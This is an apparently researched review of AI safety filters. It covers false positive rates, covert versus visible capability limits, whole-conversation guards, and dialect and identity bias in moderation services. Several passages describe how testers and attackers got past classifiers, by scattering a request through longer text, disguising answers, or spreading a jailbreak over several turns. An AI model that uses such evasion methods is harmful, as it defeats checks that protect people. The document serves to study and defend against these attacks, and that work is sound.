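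Anthropic at first treated requests about building advanced AI models differently. It planned to make Fable 5 less effective in about 0.03% of traffic, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, without notifying the user or switching to another model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted this plan on his blog on 10 June. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), and Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

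In the apology, which Willison also quoted, Anthropic explained that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. But a researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer could not have told a false positive from an ordinary model mistake, so they could not have reported it.

OpenAI responds to risky requests in several ways. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, sent suspicious security requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and told the user it had done so. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a check that can delay or withhold an answer. If an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the check on everything that account sends, including questions on other subjects.

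People can also lose access after repeated flags. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business customer whose traffic looks suspicious can temporarily lose access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. If the business gives OpenAI a code for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend one user after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI may also block a user's code for suspicious biology or chemistry activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it cannot currently unblock a code, so a false positive at that stage does far more damage than one refused question.

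### False alarms and missed requests

Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5, in its first days, sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. The filter was applying its rules correctly, because Anthropic had decided to block almost all biology. The results still resemble the old identity-term errors, in which a single word could raise a comment's score.

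Security work has similar problems. Anthropic tells users to expect high rates of switching even during routine security tasks. A filter it introduced at the end of June flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than the previous one did. OpenAI warned before releasing its Astra model that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). None of these warnings includes a false positive rate.

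Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity filter made more mistakes than its biology, distillation and AI-development filters. As of September 2026, the company charged for requests that those three filters blocked before the model produced any output, and said that false positives were rarest in those categories. It did not charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter blocked at the same point.

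Later versions intervened less often. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and its filters were still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early tests of Fable 5.2. Combined, the two cybersecurity reductions would mean that the filter fires about 16% as often as before, though Anthropic measured them on different sets of products.

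Part of the first reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in software, which the filters on Fable 5 blocked. It still can't write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems. Anthropic describes the result as fewer false positives, but flagging a search for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rules. A company can therefore reduce its false positives by redefining them. The new definition seems sensible here, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as before. The number of blocked requests can't confirm that, because it doesn't include the harmful requests that got through.

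General-purpose filters still miss harmful requests in unusual wording. Machlovi and colleagues tested a prompt requesting a ridiculous story about time-travelling cybernetic flamingos that attack news websites, including the script they would run. OpenAI's endpoint flagged it, but Llama Guard and NVIDIA's guard model classified it as safe. The researchers chose their examples to show how hard such cases are, so the results don't measure how often filters miss them. Older filters also tend to miss breaches of privacy and copyright, which newer taxonomies include.

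### Narrow and broad filters

A company has to decide how many kinds of harm to cover and how much related content to block for each. There is a good case for a long list in everyday products, because self-harm, fraud and threats are far more common than attempts to build weapons. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that named categories let a service tell users why it blocked them. But each added category produces more false positives and needs its own testing. Developers can give much more attention to a filter for a few severe harms, and such a filter doesn't affect most users.

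An invented example illustrates the second decision. Suppose that 20,000 of a million requests concern biology and that 10 of those would help someone make a weapon. A filter that blocks all biology stops those 10 but also blocks 19,990 harmless requests. A narrow filter might catch 9 and wrongly block 0.05% of all harmless requests in the million, or about 500. Anthropic's two-stage filter refused harmless queries at that rate in real use. The broad filter blocks about 19,500 more harmless requests than the narrow one to stop one more dangerous request.

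That trade-off would be bad for most harms, but perhaps not for one that could start an epidemic. The narrow filter may also do much worse against experts. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If their disguises reduce the number of dangerous requests the narrow filter stops from 9 to 3, the broad filter stops 7 more than the narrow one.

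A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the filter's boundary, so if the boundary lies well inside harmless territory, the user still gets nothing dangerous. A broad filter is also quicker to build. Anthropic estimates that refining the biology filter before launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. A weaker model answers the blocked questions, so someone who asks about mitochondria loses very little.

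Professional biologists lose much more, because the filters block the questions they need the stronger model for. Both companies offer vetted users looser filters, but many people can't get them. When Fable 5.1 came out, its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, was open only to certain US organisations. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a member of a research lab complains of being "limited for half of my work" and unable to apply for trusted access as an individual. That is only one person's experience, but Fable 5.2's filters still block most biology research tasks, so scientists without special access have to do that work with a weaker model.

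## Judging single messages or whole conversations

Comment classifiers read one text at a time mainly because that was the cheapest way to collect labels. A crowd-worker can judge an isolated comment in seconds. To judge it in context, the worker also has to read the comment it answers, and the researcher has to make sure they do. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found that workers tended to ignore the earlier comments in a thread when shown all of them. None of the ten public datasets reviewed in the paper let a classifier pair a comment's text with the text of the comment before it.

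The interfaces were equally limited. Perspective took a short string of text as input, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that it gave the same string the same score wherever the string appeared.

"She leaves work at six and walks home through the park" is harmless as a reply to someone asking when a friend will arrive for dinner, but dangerous as a reply to a violent former partner asking where to find her alone. "Kill them all, and crush the eggs too" sounds like a threat unless the reader knows that it answers a gardener's question about slugs.

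### How often context changes a label

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages to two groups of crowd-workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the comment being answered, called the "parent". Three people in each group judged every comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were judged toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't.

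The study had no control in which both groups saw the same thing. Two groups of three people will sometimes disagree about a borderline comment, so a few of the 13 labels might have differed anyway.

To find out whether context helps classifiers, the researchers collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half of them labelled in context. They trained some models to read only the comment and others to read the parent as well, then tested them all on comments labelled in context. BERT classifiers had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76 without the parent and 0.73 to 0.75 with it. Perspective's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when the researchers joined the parent and the comment into one text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tests could easily have missed a modest benefit because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which left about 30 for each test.

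Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments set, which people had already rated without context. Five new raters judged each comment with its parent. The label changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same share as in the earlier Wikipedia study. Xenos and colleagues describe their results as consistent with that study, although most of the labels changed from toxic to harmless, while on Wikipedia more had changed from harmless to toxic. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Some of the shift may come from using different raters.

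Giving Perspective the parent comment made no visible difference to its average error on the whole set, but it clearly reduced the error on comments for which context had shifted the share of objecting raters by at least 20 percentage points. Part of that gain may have little to do with understanding the conversation. Most comments whose ratings changed were rated less toxic in context, so adding almost any polite text could have helped by diluting the rude words.

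The way researchers pick comments can explain why context seems useless in one test and useful in another. Suppose that 5% of comments depend on context. A classifier that reads single comments gets 90% of the ordinary ones right but only 40% of the context-dependent ones. A second classifier also reads the parent comment and gets 70% of the context-dependent ones right, with no change on the rest. On a random sample, overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 89%, a gain that a small test would probably miss. If half the sample depends on context, accuracy rises from 65% to 80%.

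Samples with many context-sensitive comments are hard to collect. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict which comments were context-sensitive and used it to pick 250 from a pool of two million. Clearly more of these were context-sensitive than in a random sample of 250.

A random sample is a fair test of a newspaper's filter because most commenters aren't trying to fool it. A chatbot's attackers can deliberately make each message depend on earlier ones, as the crowd-workers did in the last round of Dinan and colleagues' experiment, so a random sample is a poor test of a chatbot's filter.

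### Predicting when a conversation will turn hostile

Moderators often want a warning before anyone writes an insult. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) introduced the task of predicting from a civil opening exchange whether one participant would later attack another. People guessed correctly 72% of the time. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) built a model that updates its forecast as a conversation develops, since nobody knows in advance when it will end.

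Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on conversations from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility, and the best model predicted whether this would happen with 71.0% accuracy. Versions of the leading models that could not use the earlier comments were at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate, so most of the usable evidence was in the latest comment. The earlier comments were more useful for recognising that an argument had calmed down. Versions that could use them scored about 6 points higher on a measure that rewards models for withdrawing false warnings and penalises them for withdrawing correct ones.

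Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, turned the task into a game for nine volunteers. In their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model. They missed more attacks than the model did, but gave false warnings in only 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2%. On average, they gave warnings at a lower level of tension, as estimated by the model, than the model did, so they weren't simply slower to worry. They seemed to hold back when they expected people to calm down.

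The researchers imitated this by having a language model write ten possible next replies whenever the forecast crossed the threshold. If at least eight of them brought the forecast back down, the system waited. This reduced the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. On a forum where one conversation in twenty turned hostile, about 12% of the warnings would be correct at the same error rates.

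### What a chatbot filter can read

A chatbot company can give its filter the prompt, the answer, both together or the entire conversation.

| What the filter reads | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | One check before the model writes anything | Blocks prompts that the model would have answered safely |
| Answer alone | Checks during or after writing, with a wasted answer if it blocks | Misses answers whose meaning depends on the prompt |
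| Prompt and answer | The same, with more text to read | Misses a request spread over earlier messages |
| Full history | Grows with the conversation | Overlooks a short harmful part among many harmless messages |

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the first and third options. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another language model label the answers. Of these prompts, 53% were already labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven. A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would have stopped many requests that the models handled safely. The problem is somewhat smaller than this gap suggests, because in two of the four prompt sources "malicious" meant an attempt to override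 the model's instructions, which may not involve asking for anything harmful.

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts paired with answers. When they withheld the answers at test time, four classifiers' AUPRC fell from 0.65–0.71 to 0.38–0.51. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, fell from 0.885 to 0.052, close to chance. This test may underrate prompt filters, since a classifier trained only on prompts might have done better. Given the first 30% of the answer, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with full answers, so a service could stop many harmful answers early.

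Adding the answer had barely helped on ToxicChat, where the labels described the prompts. The labels here describe the answers, so it makes sense that the answer matters more.

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past them by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the company's follow-up paper, describes an "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt first and then evaluates each new part of the answer together with what came before it.

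Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which is less than half the rate. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so the improvement could partly be luck. The new system also used a larger model to check answers, so reading the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. Anthropic offset that increase mainly by putting checks that need less computing in front of it. The finished system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the chatbot, and testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

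### Reading the full history

Some harm is visible only across several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes sessions that break a policy even though each message on its own scores below the threshold. For example, a user might ask separately about someone's employer, gym and route home, then combine the answers to find that person. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) covers chatbot conversations that gradually escalate emotionally, which a filter looking for toxic wording may miss.

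*LLaVAShield* (2025) gives an idea of how much a narrower filter can miss. It tested guards on 129 unsafe conversations containing text and images. Three guards that read only the images, only the text or only single turns each caught between 15% and 26% of the conversations, and together they caught 39%. A guard that read everything caught 90%. The test included no harmless conversations, so it cannot show whether the broader guard also had more false positives.

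Judging whole conversations takes more computing. If a filter rereads the conversation after each of ten equally long messages, it reads 55 message-lengths instead of ten, unless the service stores and reuses its earlier calculations. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026; not the Kim of the forecasting study) tried to reduce the computing by giving guard models only a list of the user's messages, which shortened an average conversation from about 3,100 tokens to 175. The table shows recall on SafeDialBench, a set of jailbreaks spread over several messages, after training on each format.

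| Guard model | Full conversation | List with hyphens | List with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |

The shorter format helped only Qwen3Guard, and only when it used hyphens. Replacing the hyphens with numbers cut the model's recall by almost two-thirds, although the messages were the same. A filter this sensitive to punctuation could easily fail when a service changes how it stores conversations. Recall doesn't account for false alarms.

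*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks a conversation against ten rules instead of giving the whole conversation one score. The system first looks for 15 kinds of fact, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal or the assistant has given procedural detail. The rules are written in a formal logic that can describe the order of these facts, for example that one is true at some turn and another at the next. Every rule requires substantial help from the assistant, so a harmful request that the assistant refuses does not trigger an alarm. The system can also show a reviewer which turns broke which rule. But the researchers based the rules on existing policies and known attacks, so a new tactic may not match any of them.

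### How length affects accuracy

A filter may improve as a conversation continues because it has more evidence. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.31 with all six turns of a conversation and 0.21 without the last one. Even with all six turns, it caught only 24% of the harmful conversations.

Hostile earlier messages can also make a filter less accurate. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 48.5% as such messages accumulated. The classifier usually erred by putting a harmful request in the wrong category, not by labeling it safe, and its warnings still reduced unsafe answers at the fourth turn by 52 percentage points. A clinic would have more reason to worry that the classifier flagged 45% of harmless questions.

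Existing filters do not perform consistently better or worse on conversations than on single requests. In one set of results from *Poly-Guard* (2025), 7 of 19 filters had a higher F1 score on conversations, 7 had a lower one, and 5 scored zero on both.

Long conversations also produce more false alarms if a service flags the whole conversation whenever it flags one message. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, it would flag about 10% of harmless conversations with ten messages and 40% of those with fifty. Real errors tend to cluster around particular subjects, which would lower these percentages but concentrate the false alarms on people who discuss those subjects.

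Test sets can hide these problems. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik wanted to test whether filters recognise harm that builds up gradually, but found that every gradual attack in the CoSafe benchmark had three user messages and every direct attack had one. A program could therefore tell them apart perfectly by counting messages. When they made sessions of equal length, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were both almost perfect. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard's AUC stayed at 0.997, but that of a small version of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Even these results may depend partly on style, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections.

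Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a larger gap between artificial and real conversations. They tested a detector that calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it begin its answer with "Sure", then compares that change with the one typical of unsafe prompts. The detector had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were machine-written, but 0.76 when they were real conversations from WildChat. A threshold chosen on the machine-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the harmless real ones.

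On the real conversations, the detector did best when it scored each user message separately and used the highest score, even for long conversations. Adding earlier messages apparently diluted the signal from the harmful one. With a different chatbot, reading the full history worked best, but the detector then performed close to chance. Neither result supports a general rule about how much history a filter should read.

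Chatbots become less reliable under sustained pressure, which gives filters more to catch. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one language model repeatedly try to get harmful answers from three others. The share of safe answers fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% by turn 101. A safety classifier labelled the answers, so some of the measured decline may be due to classifier errors.

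### Harm across sessions and accounts

A filter that reads a whole conversation still cannot see the user's earlier conversations. Someone can ask for each part of a dangerous procedure in a separate chat, or divide the questions among several accounts. Other schemes can be detected only from the number of messages. One polite message about an undelivered parcel is ordinary, but thousands of similar messages to strangers suggest fraud.

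To find such patterns, a company has to keep records of what people asked and link their sessions. Linking separate accounts may also require payment details, device information or network addresses. These links can be wrong, since families share computers and offices share a network address. One person's suspicious requests could then count against others who share the computer or address.

The records are sensitive even if every conversation is harmless. Questions about a medicine, a divorce lawyer and a new town can together reveal something the user has told nobody. Leaking the records would expose far more than leaking a single chat, and people who know the company keeps them may avoid asking about illness or abuse. Keeping only flags and deleting the conversations would reduce this risk but make false positives harder to correct, as with AI Dungeon's private stories.

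Longer records also contain more false flags. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, a rule that acts on any flag would eventually affect most regular users. A company can wait for repeated flags instead, but virologists and security researchers will get those through their ordinary work.

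## Do current filters still treat dialects and identities differently?

Filters also wrongly flag people more often when they discuss certain groups or write in certain dialects. Researchers showed this for comment filters between 2017 and 2021, and since 2024 several teams have run similar tests on commercial services, guard models and general language models. Many filters still score harmless text about gay people too high. Others miss harmful text when it is in a dialect or attacks women.

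### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They took their texts from four public datasets and balanced each so that half the texts were hateful. The table shows two of the four. Civil Comments contains long comments with open hate, while much of ToxiGen is machine-written text that demeans a group without using slurs.

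| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The paper prints 33.2% for the ToxiGen hate that OpenAI's endpoint missed, but the accuracy and false positive rate it gives imply about 54%.

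Every service except Google's missed more than half of the veiled hate, and Google's caught more only by also flagging 39% of the harmless statements. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Perspective missed the most, but its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.829, so a lower threshold would have caught much more.

To isolate the effect of identity terms, the researchers replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority in about 35,000 sentences, most of them from templates by Dixon and colleagues. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while the broader LGBTQ+ label raised it by 0.05. Words for Latin American people tended to lower it slightly. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias in this test.

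The team also masked individual words in misclassified texts to see which ones affected the score. On ToxiGen, "gay" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to false positives from OpenAI's endpoint, while "lucky" and "health" were among those that contributed most to misses. Two of the researchers then sorted about 2,000 errors by type. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 15% of OpenAI's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's, but only 6% of Perspective's, perhaps because Jigsaw had added harmless text about these groups to its training data. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. The two researchers thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives really were hateful, so some of the measured errors come from the datasets' labels.

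These results describe OpenAI's older text model, which the company replaced with omni-moderation a month after the tests ended.

The group a filter serves worst can also depend on the sample. *HateBench* (2025) reports that on machine-written text, Perspective's F1 for hate speech ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians. On human-written text, the lowest score was for migrant workers and the highest for bisexual people.

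### Equal flagging rates

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Google's service and one from the company Clarifai on Jigsaw comments that mentioned one social group each. Their main measure, the demographic parity difference, compares how often a filter flags comments about two groups:

DP = | P(flagged | minority group) − P(flagged | majority group) |

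A difference of 0 means the filter flags both groups' comments equally often. For OpenAI's endpoint, the difference was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. Sexual orientation had the largest difference at all four services.

This measure does not account for whether the flags are correct, so even a perfect filter fails the test if people post more abuse about gay people than about heterosexual people. A second measure, conditional statistical parity, reduces this problem by making the same comparison only among comments that another classifier has rated as negative towards the group. It does not remove the problem, because negative comments range from mild criticism to threats.

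The measure can also make a bad filter look fair. Google's service came close to parity on both measures, but so did the researchers' baseline, which flagged comments at random. Google's service flagged far more comments than the others, partly because Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any of its 16 labels scored at least 0.5, and some of those labels have little to do with safety. Hartmann and colleagues' figure of 58.4% for harmless Civil Comments also suggests that it flags too many comments. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold to 0.7, Google's parity got worse and Perspective's improved.

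They also had GPT-3.5 rewrite each comment, then measured how much the share of flagged comments changed. For OpenAI's endpoint, the share changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, with the largest change for comments about sexual orientation. For Perspective, it changed by 7 to 14 points. Translating one sentence of each comment into German and back changed the share much less, by at most 6 points for OpenAI.

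Most of the comments that OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai originally flagged were unsafe, and most lost their flag after being rewritten. The researchers read 200 rewritten Jigsaw comments and judged that only 19 had become harmless, so they count most of the lost flags as failures. Their examples make this less clear. GPT-3.5 changed "slob" to "unkempt" in one comment and "ignorant" to "uninformed" in another. The comments are still critical but less rude, and Perspective scores rudeness. A lower score is therefore reasonable, although a filter meant to detect hatred of a group should not depend so much on politeness.

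### Language models and hatred of women

General language models are now much better at recognising harmless mentions of a group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026. Averaged over hateful and harmless cases, each model was right more than 95% of the time. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its test cases may have been in the models' training data.

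The main comparison used 421 sentence templates that HateCheck fills with the name of each of seven groups. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap for GLM-5.3-Flash was 1.6 points. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, such as "Women are just so sickening."

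The models also had to explain their verdicts. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught the version about at least one other group. In 22 of these, it described the hostility towards women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but treated the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, but the verdicts did change with the group. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did not close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic.

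The overall results seemed to show more false positives for text about some groups than others, but the differences largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. Most of the differences came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. When Chance and Chang tested reclaimed slurs, giving a model explicit definitions changed its explanations more than its decisions.

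### Guard models and a list of sexual words

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters that developers use to clean training text and three guard models. One of the filters was the Shutterstock word list that Google used for C4. They ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, and compared how often each one flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

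| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase's list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma, a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

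The word list and the guard models flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those about cisgender people. The guard models agreed in part with the word list. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama Guard scored 0.25 and the other two about 0.50. This doesn't prove that the guard models flag sentences because of the listed words, since a sentence with a sexual word is often about sex, and a guard model may have a rule against sexual content.

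The rates are also high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Many sentences about transgender people may have entered this set because they contained a sexual word, and many others because they contained an insult. Guard models could therefore flag the sentences about transgender people more often without reacting to the word "transgender". A swap test like Hartmann's would settle this, but the study did not include one. The researchers also raised Qwen3Guard's rates by counting its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

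The strangest result is that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned people from Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and the Shutterstock list 99.3%, but Dolma flagged only 8.1% and the list of slurs 0.2%. The researchers describe this as the erasure of a marginalised group. The pattern could also arise if many of the sentences came from similar pornographic pages, which would contain sexual words but few insults. Without a count of the websites the sentences came from, the result is weak evidence of bias against a nationality.

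Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them from a training set. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. These figures don't mean that nine flags in ten are wrong in ordinary use:

- The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, so the sample contained more doubtful flags than usual.
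- The students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, while the guard models checked it against rules for chatbots. One sentence worth keeping for the visibility of sex workers was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which a chatbot company might reasonably block.
- The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46, so much of that agreement could be chance.

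The students' answers support the narrower claim that a company using these guard models to clean training text would lose a lot of material that some readers consider useful, including political opinions and medical advice.

### Dialect prompts for image generators

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran the most controlled of the recent dialect tests. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five dialects, which gave them 23,080 dialect prompts to compare with the standard versions. They ran these through OpenAI's endpoint and two open filters, including NSFW-T, a small classifier for unsafe text.

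| Prompts written in | Harmless, flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful, flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful, flagged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English (AAE) | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

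NSFW-T penalises some dialects but not all. Its false positive rate was twice as high for African American English (AAE) as for standard English, and nearly three times as high for Chicano English. It scored a harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. But Indian English made little difference, and NSFW-T flagged harmless Jamaican English only half as often as standard English.

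OpenAI's endpoint, by contrast, almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it caught 3.1 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts in AAE and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English. Its much larger failing was that it missed 70% of the harmful prompts in standard English. In a smaller German test, it caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian.

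LatentGuard, the other open filter, caught 52.4% of the harmful prompts in AAE but only 37.3% in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but the filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. The increase in its false positive rate, from 3.8% in standard English to 8.1% in AAE, is a better reason for concern.

### The typo control and balanced training

A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, whether or not it is in a dialect. To check this, the researchers made a version of each standard prompt with random typing errors. They used CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, to measure how far each dialect prompt was from its original, then added errors until the misspelled prompt was equally far away. Subtracting the effect of the errors from the effect of the dialect leaves the part that unfamiliar text alone does not explain:

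dialect-specific gap = (dialect rate − standard rate) − (typo rate − standard rate)

For NSFW-T, the typing errors raised the false positive rate by 0.03 points, while AAE raised it by 16.8 points. Almost all of the rise for AAE therefore came from something specific to the AAE prompts.

The control is less conclusive for OpenAI's endpoint. Typing errors reduced its detection of harmful prompts by 1.2 points, over a third of the drop for AAE. In the Jamaican English comparison, typing errors reduced detection by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the dialect. Much of the endpoint's dialect gap may therefore come from a general weakness with unusual spelling. Two texts at the same CLIP distance from the original may also differ in how unfamiliar they are to OpenAI's model.

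The researchers then trained a classifier with the same design as NSFW-T on different mixtures of their prompts, keeping the total number fixed. When it was trained only on standard English, its false positive rate for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average, though this gap varied widely between training runs. Training on equal amounts of standard English and each dialect eliminated the gap. Even 1% of dialect prompts, or about 40 examples, reduced it to 0.1 points.

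This works for the same reason Jigsaw's balancing text did. When the training data contains spellings such as "lil'" and "an'" in both harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier can learn that they don't predict harm. Each rewritten prompt also kept the label of its original, which avoided the problem of disputed labels that Sap and colleagues studied in AAE tweets.

A real filter would probably need more than 40 examples. The balanced classifier was right almost 100% of the time, which suggests the test was easy. The harmless prompts came from captions of ordinary photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the subject often revealed whether a prompt was harmful. The same model also wrote the dialect in both the training and test prompts.

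No speakers of the dialects checked the prompts. In one published example, GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell", which adds mild swearing as well as dialect. The researchers had another model translate every prompt back into standard English and found that OpenAI's verdict on the result matched its verdict on the original 98.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the subject stayed the same, but the second translation could have removed any swearing that the first one added.

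### Human-written dialect, judges and refusals

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score possible answers while a developer trains a chatbot to give the answers people prefer. Reward models do not filter messages, but they affect what the chatbot learns to say or refuse. When software had converted the texts to African American English (AAE), the models less often picked the answer that people preferred. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. All 17 also scored the standard versions higher than the AAE ones. However, using machine-written dialect can itself change a test's results.

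When people had written both the AAE texts and the standard English versions, only six models significantly preferred standard English and nine preferred AAE. Reward models normally score a response to a user's prompt, but this test left the prompt empty, so the difference may not be due to the writing alone. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the gaps in Kim and colleagues' study as estimates for real AAE speakers.

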